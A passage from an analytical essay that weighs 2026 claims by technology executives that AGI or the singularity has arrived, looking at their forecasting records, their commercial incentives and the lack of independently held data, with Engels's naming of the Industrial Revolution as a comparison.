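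The test of foresight is the hardest to apply. Stripe says that events have already proved many wise people's predictions wrong, and Musk's forecast of AGI by 2025 failed. But Altman correctly predicted in June 2025 that AI systems would produce novel scientific insights in 2026, which would have taken luck if the near future had become unpredictable. His company has also signed computing contracts worth some $710 billion over several years, by Infobae's count, which suggests that it expects to know roughly how much computing it will need. A proper test would compare how accurately similar forecasters answered similar questions a year ahead in 2016 and in 2026.

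### Who gains from the name

Most of the declarations came at convenient moments. Musk made his in January as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. Electrek (2026) lists his missed predictions and interprets his later talk of AGI as an attempt to tie Tesla to the excitement about AI while its car sales fall. Hassabis used the word to close a product show. Stripe used it to explain an acquisition that Axios priced at more than $8 billion, and to argue that staying private was an advantage in such times. Clark spoke a month before Anthropic sold shares to the public. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (fasterplease) calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" and describes his essay as partly an attempt to persuade.

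People can profit from AI and still reject the word "singularity". Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that most AI systems run on, and few people have gained more from the boom. He said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, but The Week reports that he dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up".

Self-interest probably affects how vague the claims are more than whether people make them. Declaring that AGI had arrived used to have consequences for OpenAI, because its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft required an independent panel to verify the declaration. Nobody has to verify a claim that the singularity has arrived, so an executive can make one without risking a contract and say a few months later that it is still to come.

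The people who named the Industrial Revolution were not neutral either. Engels worked for his family's cotton firm in Manchester and wanted a communist revolution. His account has lasted partly because later historians could check it against wages, censuses and factory records that he did not control. Most of the data behind the declarations of 2026 belong to the companies that made those declarations, and public statistics so far show mainly a rise in one-person firms.
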